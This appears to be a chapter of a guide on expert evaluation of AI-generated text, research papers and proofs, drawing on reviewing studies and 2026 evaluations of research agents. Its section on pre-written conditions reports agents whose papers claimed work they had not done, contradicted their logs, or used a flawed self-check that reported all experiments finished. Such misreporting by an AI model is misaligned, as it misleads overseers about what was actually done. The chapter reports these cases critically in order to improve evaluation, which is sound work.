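As in the trial with lay judges, at least three experts should score each text independently. They should read the texts in different random orders. The evaluator should save these scores before any discussion, because experts may shift their scores toward those of the most confident person in the group.

How to settle a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If one reviewer reports an error that the others missed, the others should examine the evidence and accept or refute it. They should not decide by vote, because two reviewers who overlooked a drug interaction would outvote the one who noticed it. If reviewers interpreted a criterion differently, the evaluator should rewrite it and have them rescore all the texts on it. If they disagree about how important a result is, there may be no error to correct, and the report should describe the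 range of opinion.

### Reporting the results

Published evaluations often leave out details that readers need to assess them. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, 44 of which included human evaluations. Only nine of the 44 described the instructions or the interface, and two released the individual judgments. Of the 33 that used several judges per summary, 12 reported how well the judges agreed.

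A write-up of an expert review should include the reviewers' fields, the rubric, the time they spent, their individual scores before discussion, and the share of planted errors they found. It should also account for outputs that the experts never saw. Suppose a developer generates 200 reports, discards 190, and has experts read the other ten. If they approve eight, the approval rate is 80% for the selected reports, but the system produced only eight approved reports in 200 attempts. The experts should also read a random sample of the discarded reports, which may include good work.

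### The NeurIPS experiments

Even carefully organized panels of equally qualified people may reach different verdicts. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, from 2021.

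| Measure | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with opposite decisions | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, largely because they rejected most of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. In the 2021 figure for opposite decisions, 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews are counted as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

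Some of these papers were close calls. In 2021, the senior reviewers who recommended decisions could note that a paper might reasonably move up or down. Counting these close calls as agreements lowers the share of opposite decisions from 23% to 16%. But the committees agreed even less about the best work. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. If a developer presents the three outputs that a panel liked best, the selection may therefore reflect that panel's taste.

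Discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Agreement within one panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would reach the same decision.

Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide the variation in about 6,000 individual scores into three parts. The quality that reviewers agreed on accounted for about 46%, each reviewer's general strictness for 9%, and individual opinion about particular papers for the remaining 45% or so. Correcting for strict reviewers, as many conferences do, therefore leaves most of the disagreement in place.

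Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores also had almost no correlation (0.05) with citations over the next seven years. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones. As with GPT-3's counseling replies, a narrow range of scores may have lowered the correlation among accepted papers, and citations are only a rough measure of quality.

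These experiments concern overall verdicts on research, which include opinions about novelty and importance. Experts may agree more about whether a dose is correct. But reviewers can also disagree about specific concerns. In 2021, one committee flagged 23 of the papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three were flagged by both. An evaluator worried about a rare problem should ask every reviewer about it directly.

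### Errors that reviewers miss

Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. Godlee et al. put eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned, on average, two of the eight weaknesses each.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyzed a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

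A short training course made little difference to reviewers. ASAPbio, an organization that promotes open communication in the life sciences, notes that trained reviewers initially found more major errors than untrained ones, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Evaluation panels should therefore train just before the review.

Reviewers may also notice more errors than they report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from one of the *BMJ* experiments said they had given the editors three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. Stopping there is sensible, since an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. But stopping early can't explain the whole shortfall, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. An evaluator who wants a complete list should ask for one and pay for the extra time.

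More reviewers would find more errors, though not in proportion to their number. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, about the rate for the first *BMJ* paper, three reviewers together would find

1 − 0.71³ = 0.64

or 64% of the errors. The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. Giving them different jobs should help. One could check the statistics, another the references and a third whether the conclusions follow from the results. The last job is easy to neglect. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a fictitious paper's results did not support its conclusions.

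### Bias, fatigue and unfamiliar subjects

The specialists who know a question best often have their own approach to defend. Smith warns that a reviewer doing the same kind of research is probably a direct competitor, and that some reviewers have written unfairly harsh reports to delay a rival's work. A reviewer can also be biased unintentionally. Someone who has spent years studying a disease through laboratory experiments may see a report based on patient records as second best, even if the analysis is sound.

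Excluding everyone with a stake in the question could leave no specialists. A panel can instead include people from competing schools of thought, who are likely to notice different weaknesses. The review form should have separate questions for whether the method is valid and whether the reviewer would have chosen it. If reviewers from one school consistently give lower scores to work from another, the evaluator should report the two groups' scores separately.

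Tired or rushed experts may read no more carefully than hurried crowdworkers. In the university chatbot project, Szymanski and colleagues interviewed an expert who wrote practice conversations for only 15 to 20 minutes at a time because the prompts became repetitive, and who chose the more interesting prompts to stay engaged. If reviewers chose their own texts this way, the dull ones might get too few reviews. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores, although the reviewers were less confident in them.

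Sessions should be short, and the evaluator should assign the texts. Repeating an early text near the end, with a few details changed, can show whether reviewers' standards have drifted.

Experts working outside their specialty are harder to detect, because they can sound as authoritative as specialists. A heart surgeon reviewing a report on depression knows what medical papers look like and may approve a report that only looks right. The evaluator can include a practice text with planted errors from the report's specific field, and remove reviewers from topics where they miss most of the errors. Reviewers should see the answers only after finishing, because the test can't be reused with anyone who knows them.

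### Planning a panel

Suppose a hospital wants to compare two systems that write reports on drug safety. It collects 60 texts: 20 reports from each system, ten human-written reference texts and ten reports with five planted errors each. An expert takes about two hours to review each text, close to the average for the medical manuscripts, and the hospital pays an assumed $100 an hour.

With three reviewers per text, the hospital needs 180 reviews, which take 360 hours and cost $36,000. It could hire 12 experts to review 15 texts each. Four hours per expert for writing criteria and practicing adds 48 hours. If reviewers disagree on a quarter of the texts and another expert spends two hours settling each disagreement, that adds 30 hours. The total is 438 hours, or $43,800, not counting the hospital's own staff.

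The Spearman-Brown formula, which the previous section used for panels of three, shows how much the average score becomes more reliable with more reviewers:

R_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer's score, which is the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores on the same texts. R_k is the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers each.

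The 2014 NeurIPS experiment provides a realistic starting point. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, with about three reviewers on each committee. Solving the formula for a single reviewer gives

r = 0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55) = 0.29

The table applies this value to the hospital's 60 texts. The costs cover reading only.

| Reviewers per text | Reliability of the average | Hours | Cost |
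|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 120 | $12,000 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 240 | $24,000 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 360 | $36,000 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 720 | $72,000 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1,200 | $120,000 |

Going from one reviewer to three raises reliability by 0.26 and costs $24,000, while going from six to ten raises it by only 0.09 and costs $48,000. Clearer criteria may be a better investment. If clearer criteria raised the reliability of one reviewer from 0.29 to 0.50, three reviewers would reach 0.75, which is higher than six reviewers would reach with the old criteria. The hospital should estimate r from a small pilot, because drug-safety reports may be easier to agree on than machine-learning papers.

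The formula measures how well a panel can distinguish one text from another. If the hospital only wants to know which system is better on average, it should usually collect more reports instead of adding reviewers. With 60 reviews per system, it could have three experts read each of 20 reports or one expert read each of 60. If r is 0.29, using 60 reports makes the margin of error on the system's average score about 20% smaller. Every expert should read reports from both systems, so that a strict reviewer doesn't put either at a disadvantage.

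Averaging can also hide a serious error that only one reviewer found. If two reviewers give a report 5 out of 5 and the third gives it 1 because of the warfarin advice, the average is a respectable 3.7. The hospital should record dangerous errors separately and reject any report with a confirmed one, whatever its average score.

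## Judging generated research

A research paper is worth publishing if its claims are correct, new and important. These qualities are among the hardest to judge in any text, and a lay judge of research has few others to assess. A lay reader can check a medical leaflet by looking up the drugs, but cannot look up a research paper's main finding in a reference book because the finding is supposed to be new.

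The generated report on ibuprofen and bleeding from the previous section could read just as well even if its comparison of patients were unfair, if another team had published the same result years ago, or if the difference were too small to affect what any doctor prescribes.

Good writing used to be a weak sign of good research, since people who write carefully often work carefully too. In a 2025 *Science* article, Kusumegi and colleagues examined manuscripts from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. They concluded that sophisticated language was becoming an unreliable sign of a manuscript's merit as researchers adopted language models. An editor who skims submissions for clumsy prose will now reject some sound work and let through a lot of well-written work with no substance.

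Evaluators have therefore tried increasingly demanding ways of judging generated research, and it has generally looked worse the more closely experts examined it.

### Ideas on paper and in practice

The cheapest method is to ask experts to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write a proposal within ten days. Each proposal was about prompting, or how to word requests to a language model, and addressed one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy.

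A program built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote competing proposals on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 5% that remained. Si and colleagues used 49 of its top-ranked ideas and a second set of 49 that the first author picked by hand from the same pool. The two sets had only 17 ideas in common.

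Si and colleagues took unusual care to keep the writing from influencing the judges. Every proposal followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. The first author then checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the human and generated proposals apart were right only half the time.

In a study by Si and colleagues, 79 researchers rated generated ideas as significantly more novel than human ones across 298 blind reviews. They also rated the generated ideas slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference. Si's team acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge from a proposal, and planned a second study to test whether the ratings predict how the research turns out.

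For that study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the generated ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing whether it was human or generated. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Four or five of 58 expert reviewers then read each paper blind, along with its code. The table shows average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas.

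| Score | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Generated ideas, on paper | Generated ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The generated ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, going from higher than the human scores to lower. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random rather than by score, so the drop can't be the usual decline that follows when people pick the highest-rated candidates.

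Whether the human ideas were better in the end is less certain. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate piece of evidence, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. If each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant. The second analysis is safer, because reviewers of the same project are all reacting to the same idea and the same researcher's work. With m reviews per project and a correlation of r between two reviews of the same project, n reviews carry about as much information as

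n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

reviews of separate projects. With 181 reviews, about 4.2 per project, and the correlation of 0.29 estimated earlier for NeurIPS reviewers, the result is only 94. A reader of any expert evaluation should check whether the authors counted reviews or texts.

The reviewers' comments help to explain the drop. When reviewers saw only a proposal, many assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful", but that it might equally well teach nobody anything. Once there were results, almost all reviewers considered them. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which had attracted little attention at the proposal stage.

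Some generated ideas also included plans that were impractical to carry out. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Six of the 24 generated ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way, compared with none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions, so impractical plans explain only part of the gap.

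The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea doesn't change what others have published. Perhaps an impressive description made a method sound more original than its code was. The second study also used different reviewers, which could have lowered the scores, but the novelty scores for the human ideas hardly changed.

Si and colleagues studied only prompting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. The warning about judging ideas on paper is more lasting, because scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases. Generated ideas that were rated more exciting on paper even tended to be rated less exciting in practice. Reviewing an idea on paper cost less than $60, while carrying it out and reviewing the result cost about $2,850, plus computing. Carrying out only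 the highest-rated proposals would save money but may easily leave out the best ones.

### Borrowed ideas

An expert may rate an idea as novel only because they have not read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi examined this problem in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), using code that Si had released for generating proposals. They asked experts to look for plagiarism rather than give a general impression. The experts found a significant amount, including cases that had passed several rounds of filtering and expert review. Automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate.

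A model can describe an existing method in new words and give it a new name, so a program that compares wording will find little overlap with the original. A reviewer who knows the original will still recognize the method, but no reviewer knows every paper. A search by several people from neighboring specialties is therefore more reliable than one specialist's memory.

The review form should ask for the closest earlier work and what the new text adds to it, rather than only for a novelty score. Others can check an answer that names a paper. A search can show that an idea is old but can't prove that it is new, so the evaluator should report how long the reviewers searched and where. Reviewers should also search for the sources of some human proposals, because researchers reinvent old methods too.

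### What one acceptance shows

A developer can also submit generated papers to real peer review. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known attempt in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Their system, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, and produces a finished paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers, with the organizers' permission, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually with lower standards. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers at the workshop were generated, but not which ones.

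One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the top-scoring paper, as they had planned to do with any accepted paper, but the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise.

This was an achievement for a system that had written everything from the title to the references, but it shows little about how often the system succeeds. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If each generated paper had the same 70% chance, at most one of the three would get in 22% of the time. If each had only a 20% chance, at least one would get in 49% of the time. The system could therefore be as good as the average author at the workshop or much worse.

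Yamada and colleagues also chose the three papers by picking out the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, only at greater cost. But a user who asks the system for one paper should not expect it to be as good as the selected ones.

The successful paper's subject may also have helped, since it reported a disappointing result in deep learning and the workshop was about such results. Yamada and colleagues themselves judged that one of the papers was good enough for a workshop but none for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

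A developer can easily avoid selection by deciding in advance to report everything. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) fixed the instructions for a research system and then reported five consecutive runs, each of which produced a complete paper. The set of runs was not entirely decided in advance, however, because the first was a pilot that Fujimura chose to count only after seeing three of the later results.

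The judges were a bigger weakness, because AI reviewers that read only the papers placed all five at or near workshop level, and no panel of experts confirmed this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews. An evaluation that relies on them may therefore be weakest at judging novelty, which is what most needs checking in generated research.

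### The original authors as graders

Peer reviewers usually have a few hours for a paper and may never have worked on its question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such review is not enough to establish whether a generated finding is correct, new and useful, even apart from the inconsistency between review committees. They propose a "shadow evaluation", in which the evaluator gives an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the web on its own, the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work.

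These graders are specialists on the exact question, because they have just spent months trying to answer it. The agent cannot copy their answer, since it isn't online or in the model's training data.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examined whether a language model's stable patterns of behavior can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the numbers inside the model. Models that make predictions from tables of data can become less accurate when new data differ from the old. The TabPFN paper, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, examined how to detect this without knowing the right answers.

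The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running on an open-source program called OpenClaw that let it use a computer and delegate tasks to other copies of the model. For each question, it had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of credit for using Anthropic's models, as well as rented processors for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no advice on the research. The original authors then filled in a NeurIPS review form:

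| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agent did all the engineering. It read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both sets of authors found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agent did not make substantial progress on either question.

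Any careful reader could see some of the faults. The TabPFN paper tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The paper also described its recommended detector differently in the main text and in an appendix.

Other faults took more knowledge to notice. In the Personas paper, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper, pointed out that this could exaggerate how well the method worked. Someone with experience in measurement might notice the circularity without having studied personas.

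Only someone who knew the earlier work could see the lack of novelty. Nguyen recognized the TabPFN paper's detector as either identical to one published method or part of another, depending on which of the two descriptions was right. He also knew from his own research that the internal signals the agent had tried don't work, so he could tell that the paper's negative results were probably correct even though its general conclusion didn't follow from them.

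The run records show how the agent arrived at such weak papers. In the Personas run, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, when a quick test gave encouraging results. In the TabPFN run, it rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It asked AI reviewers for feedback, and its own review process never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and never started over with a new approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the credit unspent.

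Both papers also ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. An evaluator who cares about the research should overlook such faults, which a person could fix in an afternoon.

### How far to trust the two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a "weak accept". Agents that could write an acceptable paper for 30% of such questions would still fail on both of two questions 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the two rejections hardly contradict that estimate.

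The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the question. Africa commented that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper", but said he would leave that out of a real review. A different approach could be a good one, and someone who has already chosen another is poorly placed to see that. The graders were also coauthors of the study, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these problems and have published the reviews so that others can check them.

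Bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low, and the reviews list specific faults that other experts can verify. A blind comparison would be more convincing. The evaluator could give the agent's paper and the original to two or three other specialists, in the same layout and without saying which was which. The original would serve as a reference text. The comparison has to happen before the original becomes public, or the specialists may recognize it.

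The choice of software and model may also have limited the agent's performance. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on the company's own agent software. The new agent found a more realistic set of data than Opus 4.8 had, but again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues do not report a score from the original authors for this run. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

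Shadow evaluations are hard to scale up because each one needs an unpublished paper, authors willing to share it, and days of their time. They suit a developer or government that wants to know whether agents can do a certain kind of research at all. Comparing ten systems requires a method that is easier to repeat.

### Conditions written in advance

One way to save experts' time is to have them set the standard before anyone generates a paper. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and describe what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. The subjects ranged from quantum computing to plasma physics and materials science, and all the work could be done on a computer. A language model turned the scientists' answers into detailed rubrics,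 and the scientists then made 112 edits to them.

Each rubric covers whether the work is honest, whether it includes everything the task required, and whether it meets the scientist's standard for success. The agents could read all the conditions in advance. Nine agents, each built on a different model, attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, graded each of the 135 submissions four times.

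None of the submissions met every condition. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed under the strict rule and under a looser one that required 90% of the conditions in a category.

| Agent's model | Honest, all conditions | Honest, at least 90% | Scientist's standard, at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
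| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failures of honesty are the most worrying result, because even an expert who read only the paper could miss all of them. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done.

Some of the false claims probably began as mistakes. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program meant to run them. It then wrote a checking program that used the same incomplete list and so reported that 41 of 41 experiments were finished. A reviewer would have had to compare the original plan with the records to notice the omission. Fujimura cites earlier work in which Luo and colleagues found that problems such as leaked test data and selective reporting are much easier to detect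 from code and logs than from the paper. Anyone commissioning a review of generated research should therefore give the reviewers the complete records and pay at least one of them to read the code.

Kirgis and colleagues found no serious misrepresentation in their two papers. They used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that falsely claimed to have completed work in nine of its 15 submissions to Lee and colleagues. In the Kirgis experiment, the main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers, and it caught five cases of invented or misreported results before they reached the final draft. The two teams also used different definitions and judges, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the extra checking.

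No submission met every condition, but this is less damning than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions concerning the research itself. If a rubric had 20 such conditions and an agent had an independent 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 3% of the time. Some conditions also require records that many good scientists would fail to supply, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Lee and colleagues had no human follow-ups to grade for comparison, so nobody knows how often a competent researcher would pass.

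The best-scoring agent was built on GPT-6 Astra, the same model that graded the papers. That agent may have been the best, but a model might also give higher grades to work that resembles its own. Lee and colleagues compared the grades with experts' opinions, which many evaluations don't do, but only for papers by three other models.

In that comparison, researchers each read three generated follow-ups to their own paper without knowing which agent had written them. Lee and colleagues split the researchers' comments into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each criticism and whether the grader had reached the same verdict.

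| Question to the original author | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Is it near the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The rubrics worked very well for the question they were designed to answer but much worse on quality and impact, where the rubric and grader together reproduced only about half of the experts' criticisms. One expert complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which is hard to turn into a condition a model can check. Lee and colleagues conclude that judging scientific merit still requires experts.

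The comparison is also one-sided. It starts from the experts' criticisms, so it shows how often the grader missed a fault that an expert saw, but not how often it reported a fault that no expert would accept. An overly strict grader could therefore do well on this test. Experts should check a sample of the grader's rejections, as they should with those of lay judges.

### Alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of it has a measurable target, which makes generated work easier to judge. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier experiments includes an Anthropic project from April 2026 that studied whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Several AI agents worked in parallel on better training methods and were scored on how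 well the stronger model performed afterwards. Anthropic reported that the agents did better than a limited human comparison.

Anyone can read such a score, but deciding what it means takes an expert. The agents might have found a method that works only on the chosen test, or used information that a real supervisor would not have. Even a genuine improvement may not carry over to situations where people are the weaker party. An evaluator should have experts examine the winning method and try it on tasks the agents never saw, rather than review every attempt.

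The Personas question is harder because it has no single score. It also concerns safety, since a model's persona can affect whether it cheats on tasks or takes unauthorized actions. The agent's paper reported that training a model to adopt certain styles did not lead to harmful behavior. Africa noted that the agent had failed to produce the harmful behavior in the first place, probably because its training texts were too few and poorly chosen. An experiment that can't produce the harm under any conditions gives no evidence that a particular method is safe, though a lay reader might find the result reassuring.

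The same paper shows how much a result's importance depends on what the field already expects. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. Africa considered this finding significant only because the earlier research had made people expect the opposite. Someone who hadn't followed that research would have found the result obvious.

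Conceptual work is the hardest to judge. An essay might argue that rewarding honest reports will make a much more capable model honest, or only better at appearing honest. No experiment on today's systems can settle the question. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, argued in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that such work is harder to evaluate than experiments, and that experts often disagree about it.

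If experts have no common standard, hiring more of them gives a more precise average of their opinions but not a more reliable verdict on the essay. An evaluator can still ask narrower questions on which experts are likely to agree, such as whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whether someone has already published the argument or a good reply to it, and whether the essay describes opposing views in a way their supporters would accept.

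The evaluator should also have the experts score some human essays that the field has argued over for years. If the experts can't agree on which of those are good, their scores for the generated essays will mean little, and their written objections will be more useful. An objection that persuades a reviewer who had approved the essay is particularly valuable, because it can't be attributed to one reviewer's prior opinion.

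## Checking generated mathematics

Mathematicians can usually determine whether a proof is valid, so a generated proof is easier to judge than an essay on alignment. It can be harder to establish whether the result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them on erdosproblems.com.

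Bloom quickly corrected the announcement. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

A referee who checked the ten solutions line by line might well have approved them all, since they were other mathematicians' published work. The announcement was wrong only about who had solved the problems. Finding the papers was still useful, because mathematicians in different areas often use different terms for the same thing. The mathematician Terence Tao considers literature searches the most immediate use for AI in mathematics.

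### Problems with secret answers

Organizers can make answers much harder to copy by choosing problems with unpublished solutions. A group of mathematicians did this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own research. They kept their solutions encrypted while other people and their AI systems tried the problems. Kirgis and colleagues later used unpublished papers for the same reason.

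Marking the attempts was slow even with the solutions available. A computer can instantly mark numerical answers, like those in the FrontierMath benchmark, but a proof can be correct without resembling the official one. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the official answers were available. The experts needed days to check the submissions properly. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought it even harder to decide whether a proof was original, because everything in mathematics has some precedent.

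Experts who need days to check solutions to ten problems cannot check hundreds in the same way. Later in 2026, OpenAI began to publish results on that scale and had a computer check many of the proofs.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, in which every expression has one exact meaning. Lean is the proof assistant that OpenAI used. The check works like this:

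1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, along with definitions of any terms that Lean's library doesn't already contain.
2. They write the proof as a series of instructions for getting from the assumptions to the conclusion.
3. Lean expands the instructions into elementary steps. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems that have already passed.
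4. If every step passes, the proof "compiles". Otherwise, Lean reports an error.

A writer can cheat in Lean in two simple ways, by typing "sorry" to skip a step or by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on.

A proof that compiles without such tricks is more trustworthy than one that a human referee has read, because Lean checks every step, including tedious calculations that a tired referee might skip. But Lean checks only whether the formal proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem.

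For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Here are two attempts to state this conjecture, in a notation close to Lean's:

> ∀ N, ∃ p, Prime p ∧ p > N ∧ Prime (p + 2)
>
> ∀ N, ∃ p, Prime p ∧ (p > N → Prime (p + 2))

The first line is correct. It states that for every number N there is a prime p such that p is larger than N and p + 2 is also prime. The second states that for every N there is a prime p such that *if* p is larger than N, then p + 2 is prime. This is trivial to prove by choosing p = 3, because 3 + 2 = 5 is prime whatever N is. A Lean proof of the second line would compile, and its author could wrongly claim to have solved a famous problem. Only a reader who understands both the conjecture and the notation would notice that an arrow had replaced an "and".

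Checking a theorem's formal statement is much less work than checking its proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results by an early version of its Astra model, each with a Lean proof. The document describing them is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A specialist who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can read the formal statements and definitions and rely on Lean to check the proofs.

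The definitions need as much care as the statement. If a definition of "prime" included 1, it would change the meaning of every theorem about primes. One safeguard is to prove easy, well-known facts from the new definitions. For example, a proof in Lean that 1 is prime would show that the definition is wrong.

### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. A group might contain a main theorem, some consequences and an alternative proof. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and specialists would need far longer than that to check it.

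OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. It warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, which it promised to correct while keeping the earlier versions public. It had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group did not endorse the results.

The first corrections came a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. It said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

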